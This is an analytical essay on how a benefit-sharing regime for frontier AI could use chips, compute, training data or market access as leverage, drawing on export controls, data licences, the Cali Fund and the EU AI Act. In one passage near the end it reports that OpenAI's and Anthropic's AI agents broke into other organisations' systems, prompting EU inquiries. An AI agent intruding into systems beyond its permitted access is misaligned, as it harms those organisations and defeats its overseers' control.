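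The November rule offers a useful method for a benefit-sharing regime. Washington controls the chip and, through it, what a data centre's owner may rent out and to whom, even years after the chip is sold. If regulators can enforce this, they could in principle enforce a rule that data centres may rent large amounts of compute only to those who have signed a contract. But the provisions are only weeks old, and their purpose is to keep compute from China for national security reasons.

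The exemption for American buyers in the five countries covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, provided the seller reports the transaction. OpenAI could put chips in a Malaysian data centre without the licence that a Malaysian company would need.

Removing that exemption would not change much, because most of American developers' computing capacity is in the United States. Export law does not apply when Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Texas. The United States would probably need a new law to make American companies sign a contract before they could buy chips or rent compute in their own country.

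### Paying to sell chips to China

The nearest existing case of payment in return for chip access also comes from the United States. In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that met earlier export limits. It lifted the ban after Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In late 2025 it let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers the president had first demanded 50%. Huang suggested 15% and accepted 25%.

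The 15% arrangement seems to have had little legal basis. News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told the administration the company would not pay because he saw no law that supported the demand. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications.

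For the H200, the US government used an import tariff. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States before going to China, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States. They probably take this route because export taxes are banned. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had also changed its licensing policy in January for sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP. It now considers applications case by case, subject to conditions, instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

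The arrangement is likely to bring in little money at present. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October, which would yield about $600 million if the tariff applied to the full price. Washington had approved nearly 580,000 H200s, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong earlier in November.

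Here Nvidia pays for permission to sell, whereas a benefit-sharing regime would make AI developers pay for permission to buy. The money goes to the American government, and poorer countries get no share. The president and Nvidia also settled the rate between themselves rather than through a standard contract.

The tariff's timing is still worth copying. It falls due on each shipment, before the chips leave for China, so Nvidia cannot take the full benefit and then default. An AI contract could likewise require a small payment with each month's compute and reserve the large promises for emergencies. Such payments would be a more reliable way to raise money than to secure help in a crisis.

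Huang's view of the payment also bears on how companies respond to their rivals' costs. He told Congress that Nvidia would comply if the rule went through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). But he said this during an investigation of Nvidia, so he had strong reason to sound cooperative.

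### What companies could use instead

**In-house chips.** Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, and Amazon has designed a line called Trainium. Anthropic uses both, along with Nvidia's. In-house chips mostly weaken a regime that relies on a single chip company, since they would help a developer if Nvidia alone refused to supply it. They would not help against a refusal by TSMC, which makes them on the same advanced production lines as Nvidia's chips, or against an American law covering all the designers.

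**Chinese accelerators.** Huawei and other Chinese AI chip designers rely largely on SMIC, China's biggest foundry, because American controls limit their use of TSMC. SMIC's revenue grew 20% to more than $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) shows it closing the gap with second-placed Samsung. This growth is limited evidence that Chinese chips could replace withheld ones, because TrendForce attributes it to computer makers building up stocks, supporting chips for AI servers and networks, and a memory shortage, not to the main AI processors. SMIC also has no access to ASML's most advanced machines.

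Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports are perhaps better evidence. It is holding back chips that its own companies want, even as their need for compute grows. Either it expects Chinese chips to be good enough soon, or it thinks ending its dependence is worth the wait. An American developer would have trouble using Chinese chips, since Washington would probably object and they are in short supply even in China.

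**Smuggling.** Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the H200s that Washington has approved for China. The real total could be much larger. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company. Some of those chips may have gone to China. Smuggling can help a developer whose own government ignores it, but OpenAI or Google could hardly hide a data centre of smuggled chips from auditors and investors.

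**Installed capacity.** Several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to AsiaOne. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 of these chips could perform 10^26 operations in nine or ten months. American developers have far more chips. A regime that announces its plans years in advance would also give companies time to stock up before contracts come into force. Making chips stop working when a licence lapses could prevent this, but only for chips sold with that feature.

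Developers also keep improving their algorithms to get more from the same hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that such progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. A contract that applied only to companies training above that level could miss a leading developer.

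Compute is still a useful control point, because the competitors of a company refused compute benefit from better methods too. Suppose a regime freezes the compute of one developer that starts level with its rivals, while the rivals double theirs every year and everyone's methods improve sixfold a year. After two years the frozen developer can do 36 times as much as before, but its rivals can do 144 times as much, leaving it with a quarter of their capacity. The gap would probably be wider in practice, since experiments need compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

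How much a company is hurt by being refused chips or computing capacity thus depends on its goals. A developer that earns its money by having the best model loses its position within a year or two, while one that only needs a capable model can wait until better methods let it build one with the hardware it already has.

### American developers

Compute gives the United States very strong leverage over American developers. They constantly need more of it, nobody else can supply enough, and a refusal would start to harm a company that rents compute within the first month. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most exposed because they depend on other companies' clouds. Google is the least exposed because it designs its own chips and owns its data centres, but it still needs TSMC and the memory-chip makers.

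Without the United States, the regime would have to work through the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Together they control every advanced lithography machine, nearly all advanced fabrication and most high-bandwidth memory, so on market share alone they could stop the growth of any American developer. Acting separately, they would be much weaker. Buyers would turn to Micron if South Korea refused to sell, and a Dutch refusal would take years to affect the supply of chips.

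These states seem unlikely to try. They would have to impose the condition on Nvidia and Google, which are among their industries' best customers, and accept American retaliation. ASML's machines depend on American technology, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. These states could more plausibly use their position to bargain for American membership than to bind American companies against the US government's wishes.

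### Chinese developers

The US government already withholds the best American chips from Chinese developers, so a regime could offer them access instead of threatening to take it away. Gomes cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong reasoning model in January 2025 despite the restrictions, as a sign that export controls alone cannot keep developers from building capable models. Chinese developers could therefore do better outside the regime than their lack of chips suggests. But they would still gain from more compute, as the reported demand for H200 chips shows.

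Under the November rule, a Chinese company that wants to rent a large amount of compute in, say, Malaysia now depends on a licence that the United States grants case by case. Washington could make a benefit-sharing contract a condition of that licence. Because the chips would stay outside China, Beijing could not stop the arrangement by blocking imports, though it could still forbid its companies to sign.

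The companies would also have to believe that their access would last. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the United States banned the H20, allowed it again for a share of the revenue, opened sales of the H200 and then restricted rented compute abroad. A company would heavily discount the value of access that changed this often, so a contract that asked for ten years of obligations in return would be a poor bargain. For Chinese developers, chips and compute are therefore a weak control point, and one that will weaken further as Chinese chips improve. That would change only if China joined the regime and made its own chips and data centres subject to the contract.

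## Withholding data

Data looks more like a virus sample than chips do, because many countries hold some of it and some of those countries want a share of what AI yields. They could withhold data from a company themselves instead of asking the United States or South Korea to withhold chips. But anyone can copy a dataset in minutes, whereas growing H5N1 takes a secure laboratory and trained staff. A developer can also keep using a model after losing access to the data it was trained on.

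### Four kinds of training data

| Kind | Who can refuse it | Copies elsewhere | What a developer would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Each website, for future visits | Yes, in free archives | Very little, unless most sites refuse |
| Licensed archives of news, books and music | The copyright owner, where the law requires permission | Often, in shops, libraries and pirate collections | Recent and specialised material |
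| State-held records, such as health data | The ministry, agency or hospital | Rarely | Little for a chatbot, much for a medical product |
| Data on poorly covered languages or populations | Whoever collected it | Often none, but a company can collect its own | Quality for those users |

Websites can ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. But the non-profit Common Crawl has given away copies of billions of pages for more than a decade, so a refusal now leaves the old copies in circulation. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained language models with and without data from the sites that had opted out by January 2025. The models' general knowledge hardly changed, though leaving out the main publishers made them worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine. These models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weaker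 evidence about frontier models.

Developers pay for some archives. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. But in the United States, a developer may not need a licence. Federal judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train models on print books it had bought and scanned. He ruled against the company over millions of pirated copies, and it settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Other courts may disagree, but under his ruling a publisher that refuses a licence can't stop a developer from buying the book and scanning it.

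Companies also pay for data that they could copy for free. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers of its paid data service. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text, so these customers are paying for fast, reliable updates. They will keep needing updates, whereas they need an old archive only once.

Synthetic data, which one model writes for training another, makes withholding data less effective. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1,000 models trained on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Rewritten text alone gave no speed-up. A developer can therefore get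 more out of the text it has, but a model cannot generate accurate test results for patients it knows nothing about.

Recordings of a neglected language are also hard to synthesise, but a company can pay for new ones. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) found only about 61 hours of public speech data for isiXhosa, a South African language with millions of speakers. They then made a new dataset with eight people, who recorded themselves on laptops and a phone. A foreign developer could do the same without a licence from anyone, unless South Africa passed a law against it.

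### Why copying defeats control

A chip regime becomes stronger as more producing states join it, but each new member that holds a copy of withheld data is another possible source of a leak. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance each year of leaking or publishing a dataset. The chance that no holder does so in five years is about 60% with five holders and less than 1% with fifty.

Releasing data lawfully ends control over it as completely as a leak does. Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, reports that funders of African datasets typically require the data to be released under CC0, a legal tool that waives all conditions on reuse. An onward-transfer clause cannot restore control, because it binds only those who signed it. A developer that finds the file on a public website has promised nothing, like a vaccine maker that downloads an influenza sequence.

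Even if a developer has broken a licence, the data's owner has to prove it. One method, membership inference, tests whether a model predicts a text unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that people using such tests cannot establish how often the results would wrongly implicate a developer. Measuring this would require the same model trained without the disputed text, which an outsider doesn't have.

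An owner can sometimes get stronger proof by planting random strings, known as canaries, in the data before sharing it, and later testing whether the model assigns them a higher probability than similar strings that the owner kept back. The proof may also be long passages that the model reproduces from the data. Cooper and colleagues (2025) extracted almost all of the first Harry Potter book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but found that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. A developer could probably remove both the canaries and the telltale passages by having another model rewrite the data before training.

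### Payment without the power to refuse

India's government has considered making AI developers pay for training data without letting owners withhold it. A committee under its industry department, the DPIIT, proposed a compulsory licence in a working paper published on 8 December 2025. According to Ikigai Law's *Exploring The DPIIT's Working Paper On Generative AI And Copyright* (2025), developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay royalties to a new collecting body as a percentage of the AI system's worldwide gross revenue, and a government-appointed committee would set the rate. Developers that had already trained on copyrighted works would have to pay too.

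The committee also tried to reduce the problem of proof. Every developer would have to file a summary of its training data. If an owner sued for unpaid royalties and the developer denied using the work, the developer would have to prove that it had not used it.

This is a tax more than a control point, since a company that refused to pay would still have the data. India's leverage would come from its courts and its large market, where it could attach the duty to sales of AI services instead of to the use of the data. If fifty countries copied the worldwide base and each charged 1% of global revenue, a developer would owe half of its revenue. An intergovernmental regime could avoid this by setting one rate and dividing the proceeds.

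The proposal has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile the Delhi High Court has made the free alternative look safer. In July 2026 it refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI, taking the provisional view that training on ANI's articles did not infringe copyright. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* notes that licences could still be required in future. But the judge thought that having to get licences from many sources would make developing a language model uneconomic, and was especially worried about Indian developers. That concern gives a country that wants its own AI industry a reason not to restrict data at all.

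India's scheme is still a proposal, but companies can already pay into the Cali Fund. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, set the fund's terms in *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). They asked companies that profit from genetic sequence data to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. These rates are indicative and apply to companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

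Some AI companies are among the expected contributors. The CBD Secretariat (2024) presented a list of sectors that includes scientific and technical services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence". A company selling a model that designs proteins from genetic sequences would therefore be covered. But the Convention on Biological Diversity exempts companies in the listed sectors that use no sequence data "directly or indirectly", and nobody has settled whether a general chatbot that learned some genetics from scientific papers uses the data indirectly. If a contributor may choose between the two rates, a loss-making AI developer could also choose the rate based on profit and owe nothing.

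The Cali Fund opened in February 2025, and its designers had mentioned raising $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). TierraViva AI, a British company, gave $1,000, and two biotechnology firms gave the rest. The fund's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) shows $1,000 in contributions for the first year, so TierraViva AI was apparently the only company to pay in 2025.

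Companies have little reason to pay, because the sequence databases are open to everyone and no country has passed a law that rewards contributions. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP (via The Straits Times) that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. She also thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure on the basis of the sum. With influenza, manufacturers aren't obliged to pay WHO either, but they rely on its network every year, and WHO has collected most of what it asked for.

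Governments discussed the fund again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, where they had planned to settle the thresholds and rates. The president's draft in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* would instead keep the indicative rates and create a working group to report to the next conference. It would also offer contributors annual certificates, which companies want as protection against being charged again by national authorities. Under the draft, the fund could make early payments only once it had raised $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

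### African licences that ask more of foreign companies

The makers of some African language datasets have tried to keep control of them by licensing them on different terms to different users. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) lets people in developing countries use a dataset free of charge. Users in high-income countries must first provide whatever benefit the dataset's owner specifies, such as money, computing infrastructure or training. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre that helped to draft the licence, explains that users in developing countries may pass the data only to others in developing countries. This restriction is equivalent to the onward-transfer clause in SMTA2.

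NOODL defines a developing country as one the World Bank does not class as high-income. Tarkowski points out that this exempts China and therefore several large AI developers. He also finds the benefit-sharing terms underdeveloped and asks what a community could do if a company ignored them.

At least two datasets use the NOODL licence. Tarkowski counted only one in April 2026, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million Kenyans speak. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, also uses the licence and requires outside companies to negotiate terms for commercial use. But its files are on GitHub, Zenodo and Hugging Face, three public download sites. A company can therefore obtain the data before deciding whether to agree to a contract, which WHO tries to avoid with viruses.

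Rajab and colleagues wrote a similar licence, Esethu, for their isiXhosa recordings. The recordings are free for research and for commercial use by African companies, while other companies pay a fee that must go towards collecting more data in the same language. Rajab and colleagues project that fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year, which looks far too optimistic. They assume monthly fees that start at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grow by 20% a quarter. Those fees would total about 16% of the original cost in a year, enough for perhaps two more hours at the same price.

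These licences also compete with free data. The licence for the South African speech dataset *Swivuriso* (2025) allows any company that credits the makers to use the data commercially. A foreign company does not need to pay for recordings in a language that such a dataset covers well.

### A contract required by law

The European Union has the most developed standard contract for data. Under its data protection law, an organisation that sends personal data to a country without adequate protection must have a legal basis for the transfer, usually a set of standard contractual clauses. The European Commission wrote the current version in 2021. The European sender and the foreign recipient both sign the clauses, and they may add terms but not weaken the clauses.

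The clauses are much more complete than the model SMTA2. They cover security, deletion, liability, governing law and termination, and limit onward transfer, usually by requiring the next recipient to accept the same terms. In most cases the recipient also submits to a European regulator and to the courts of a member state. The people whose data it receives can enforce many of the clauses, although they are not parties to the contract.

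A company in California thus takes on duties under European law without any action by the United States. The arrangement works because the sender is in Europe, where regulators can punish it. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over transfers made under the clauses. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, mostly over access from China to European users' data.

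The clauses protect privacy and don't require the recipient to share any benefits. They also require a sender to sign them, and a developer that copies public web pages from abroad has nobody in Europe to sign with, though European law may still apply to it directly. A recipient's home state can also negotiate an alternative to the clauses. Since 2023, American companies that certify under an agreement between the EU and the United States have been able to receive personal data without them.

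A group of countries could still adapt the method. Each would pass a law forbidding its hospitals, archives and broadcasters from giving data to any AI company that had not signed a common benefit-sharing contract. The contract could let an international fund claim the benefits directly, as individuals can under the European clauses. No company's home state would have to agree, but the laws would only be useful for data that AI companies had not already obtained.

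### Records that stay in a secure facility

The best way to prevent copying is never to hand over the data. A health service can keep patient records in a secure facility, let a company run its software on them there, and check everything that comes out. The company also keeps needing new records, because new patients, treatments and diseases make old ones less useful.

The EU is building such a system under its European Health Data Space regulation, which took effect in March 2025. From March 2029, companies and researchers will be able to apply for permits to use health records, including to train and test algorithms. They will work in secure computing environments and take out only anonymous results. India is also interested in controlled access. Its IT ministry launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework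 to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reported on 31 October.

In England, researchers trained Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health, on the records of about 57 million people inside a secure facility run by the National Health Service (NHS). The NHS paused the project in June 2025 after doctors' organisations complained that nobody had consulted them. A secure facility can keep a company from copying records, but patients and doctors may still object to the use itself, particularly if a foreign company profits from it.

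The facility must also control the trained model, because a company that can take the model away keeps most of what the model learned, and the health service can then withhold only later updates. But a frontier developer is unlikely to put its most valuable system on another organisation's computers, which would probably have too few chips to train it anyway. Secure facilities therefore suit smaller models, or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

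Testing a finished product may give a health service more lasting leverage. A company selling diagnostic software in Kenya would want evidence that it works on Kenyan patients, and would need to test each new version. The test records must stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train on them and get a misleadingly good score.

The value that the records add to one product limits what a regime could ask for in return. If access raises the profit on a diagnostic tool by $50 million, the company might accept a duty to supply the tool cheaply to public clinics, provided this costs it less than $50 million, but it would not promise a tenth of its computing capacity. One country would struggle to secure even the smaller duty, because the company could often go to another country with similar patients. Countries would get better terms by agreeing on a common contract before the company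 started comparing offers.

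## Withholding access to markets

Only a few countries make chips, but every government can decide what companies may sell in its country. A regime could let a developer sell its models in member countries only after it signs the benefit-sharing contract. Regulators would not need to know what data the developer had used. In September 2026, Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit group that works on access to medicines, urged the PABS negotiators to set a similar condition on sales of vaccines and drugs.

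### The argument for attaching duties to sales

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, gives the group's reasons for not relying on access to pathogens:

1. Companies can get pathogens elsewhere, as they can with influenza viruses. Many countries have already agreed to share samples outside PABS, and COVID-19 spread so widely that samples were easy to find.
2. Conditions on access slow research. Scientists combine sequences with data on patients, animals and proteins, often in open databases, and this is harder if each sequence carries its own restrictions.
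3. Use is hard to prove. An AI model trained on millions of sequences does not store them as separate records, so nobody can show that a particular one led to a new vaccine.

Love concludes that governments should attach the duty to the authorisation and sale of products, where their leverage over manufacturers is more reliable. Under the proposed text, a manufacturer that wanted to register or sell a product against the pandemic pathogen would have to show that it had a binding agreement with WHO, even if it had never used PABS material. The contract would still be with WHO, but a company that refused to sign would lose access to states' markets instead of access to the virus.

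Many developing countries want companies to sign when they get access. They argued for this in July, at a negotiating session where the group presented an earlier version of its text (Knowledge Ecology International, *IGWG 7*, 2026). Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026), in *WHO*, an article for the campaign group Third World Network, report that these countries would trace use by registering every user before it downloads a sequence. Database managers suggested searching patents and regulatory files for signs of use instead, but conceded that this would be difficult. Registration would largely solve the third problem but not the first, because a company could still get the same virus or sequence from a source that didn't require registration.

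Their other objection is about fairness. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026) argues that the annex cannot oblige states to share pathogens while leaving companies free to opt out of sharing benefits. Love's text, where states enforced it, would remove that freedom. But a country would have to hand over a virus first and then rely on drug regulators in richer countries to secure its share of the vaccine.

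Timing is also a problem. Third World Network (2026) told negotiators that each contract not concluded at the time of access leaves the world less prepared. Love's condition covers only products for the specific pathogen, so for a new disease, regulators would first apply it during the emergency. A health minister would then have to refuse their own population a vaccine because its maker had not signed a contract with WHO. Love accepts that governments could ignore the condition and that it works only if enough of them apply it.

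Manufacturers may object less to the duty itself than to making access to pathogens conditional on it. NUS Centre for International Law's *Comments on PABS Systems INB 9* (2024) reports that their federation, IFPMA, offered mandatory commitments, including donations of a share of production, in return for unconditional access to pathogens. But this was a negotiating offer, and no manufacturer had to sign anything.

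### How well the argument fits AI

The first and third premises hold for training data, which is easy to copy and hard to trace inside a model. They don't hold for chips, which come from a few factories, or for rented compute, which cloud providers measure to bill for it. The argument is therefore a good reason to withhold markets instead of data. The reason to consider markets instead of chips is political. The United States dominates the supply of compute, but Europe, India, Japan and Brazil control their own markets.

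Timing is less of a problem with AI than with vaccines. Developers sell their models every day, so governments can ask for the contract in ordinary times, and customers can usually switch to a competitor's model.

Most countries let a company offer an AI model without approval, whereas almost every country requires a regulator to approve a vaccine before sale. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions identified were in binding law, and none of the nineteen legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Most members of a regime would therefore have to pass a law before they could withhold access to their markets. China already requires developers to register public chatbots before launch, but OpenAI and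 Anthropic do not offer their services there.

### Forms a market condition could take

A government could forbid developers that have not signed from selling their models in its country. This is the closest equivalent of Love's proposal and puts the most revenue at risk, but it takes the product away from the country's own users.

**Public procurement.** A government could buy AI only from signatories, which it can often do without new legislation. The amounts are small, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts European public contracts for AI at about $3.7 billion over the twelve years to 2024. The United Kingdom spent the most, with $454 million in 2024 alone, spread over many suppliers. European governments may also be planning to buy less from American developers. The law firm King & Spalding describes a European Commission report that treats public bodies' reliance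 on foreign AI as a threat to democratic governance. A developer that expects to lose those sales anyway has little reason to sign to keep them.

Love suggests donors could also make the contract a condition of their purchases. For AI, a development bank that pays for school software in thirty countries could require every supplier to sign it, and would be a larger customer than most of those countries would be alone.

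New York moved in July 2026 to pause data-centre permits for a year (Faegre Drinker, 2026). A host country could instead grant a permit on condition that the developer reserves, say, 5% of the site's compute for local universities and hospitals. Once the data centre is built, the developer cannot move it, so the host keeps some leverage through the power supply and permits to expand. But before construction, the developer can choose another country, and most countries will compete for the investment.

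**Payments on sales.** Under Brazil's biodiversity law, companies owe 1% of annual net revenue from finished products developed from the country's genetic heritage, according to Covington's *The Nagoya Protocol at Its 10th Anniversary* (2024). Brazil still has to show that a product used its plants or animals. A charge on all AI sales would not require similar proof, but like India's proposed royalty, it would be more a tax than a control point.

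### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act is the most developed example of a large market setting conditions for frontier developers. Since August 2025, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

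Developers can start selling models in the EU without a licence, but the European Commission can intervene afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and order changes. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

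Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a standard document that accompanies the Act. Independent experts wrote it to show developers how to meet their duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company signs by filling in a form and emailing it to the Commission.

| Position on the Code | Companies |
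|---|---|
| Signed all of it | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | The large Chinese developers |

The list of signatories comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. TechInformed reports that Meta found the Code too restrictive and that xAI objected to "overreach" in the other chapters.

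Meta can refuse to sign the Code because access to the market does not depend on signing. Signatories get less paperwork and more certainty about what regulators will accept. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Code therefore differs from SMTA2, which a manufacturer must sign to receive the virus.

A benefit-sharing regime could still make market access conditional. Each member state would pass a law requiring every large developer that sells there to provide certain benefits, and signing the standard contract would be the easiest way to comply. A company that refused the contract would have to propose its own benefits and persuade a regulator that they were enough. Members would have to close their markets only to companies that neither signed the contract nor won approval for an alternative.

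The Act also allows for commitments from individual companies. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with a company before ordering it to change or withdraw a model. The company can offer commitments in that dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

The European Commission has so far enforced the AI Act mostly by asking providers questions. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks as a "first tool of choice". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Cornelißen reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly ones that were not already talking to the Commission. In September a Commission spokesman said the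 Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

The Commission then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. It found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Campaigners and two members of the European Parliament were urging EU leaders to support the full range of penalties, including fines and removal from the market.

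Nobody had reported a fine or a forced withdrawal by early December. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, notes that the detailed procedure for fines was still a draft in October. The EU has got most leading American developers to sign a document about safety and copyright, but it is untested whether they would sign away part of their revenue or compute, or whether the EU would close its market to one that refused.

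### What a developer would lose

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's report on its stock-market filing, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If the EU accounts for between a third and a half of that, it provides 11 to 17% of the company's revenue. No other market outside the United States is likely to provide nearly as much. Anthropic could lose any one mid-sized country with little damage, but losing all its foreign customers would be very costly.

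Google's parent company, Alphabet, depends more on foreign sales. In 2024 it earned 49% of its revenue in the United States and 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most of its revenue came from advertising, so a ban on its Gemini models would directly threaten only a small part of it. A fine under the AI Act, however, is a percentage of the company's total revenue, and 3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion would be $10.5 billion. Fines are therefore probably a stronger threat to Google than exclusion from the market, while the reverse is probably true for Anthropic.

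Revenue overstates the loss in both cases, because a company that leaves a market no longer pays to serve it. A developer that is short of compute loses even less, since it can use the freed capacity for customers elsewhere. But current sales understate the value of a growing market, and customers who move to a competitor may never come back.

### How many countries would have to act together

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $60 billion, including $1.2 billion from each of several mid-sized countries, and half of its revenue in each country is profit. The benefit-sharing contract would cost it $3 billion a year, regardless of how many countries require it. Under the participation condition, the developer signs only if leaving the countries that require the contract would cost it more than $3 billion a year.

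| Countries that close their markets | Revenue there | Profit lost by leaving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion | Leaves |
| Five | $6 billion | $3 billion | Could do either |
| Six | $7.2 billion | $3.6 billion | Signs |
| Six, but a quarter of sales continue from abroad | $7.2 billion | $2.7 billion | Leaves |
| Seven, with the same leakage | $8.4 billion | $3.15 billion | Signs |

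A market the size of the EU could act alone because it would account for 12% of the developer's revenue, as much as six of these countries combined. A 3% fine would not be enough by itself unless regulators could impose it every year, because a single fine would cost the developer $1.8 billion, less than one year of the contract.

The countries would also have to act as a group, opening all their markets if the developer signs and closing them all if it refuses. Otherwise the developer could offer one member a better deal, such as a new data centre, for dropping the condition. If at least six countries are needed, a coalition of eight can lose two members to such offers, but a coalition of six can't lose any. The developer may also refuse a contract that looks affordable because it expects other countries to demand one too.

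A country can make a smaller demand without a coalition. If it asks for 5% of the developer's sales there, the developer pays $60 million a year to keep a profit of $600 million. But six countries charging this rate would together collect $360 million a year, about an eighth of what the contract would cost the developer. Countries need to act together only when they ask for something whose cost to the developer does not depend on local sales, such as a share of worldwide compute in an emergency.

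Developers can meet some duties in one market without changing anything elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this in research on the AI Act. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans. Others point out that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a signatory in effect follows them worldwide. A payment on local sales is easy to confine to one country, so other countries would gain nothing from it unless the contract required that the money go to them.

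### Products that companies have held back

Developers have already delayed or withheld products because of regulation. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. According to Figueiredo (2026), the study found that 11% reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the period they studied ended before the Commission could enforce it.

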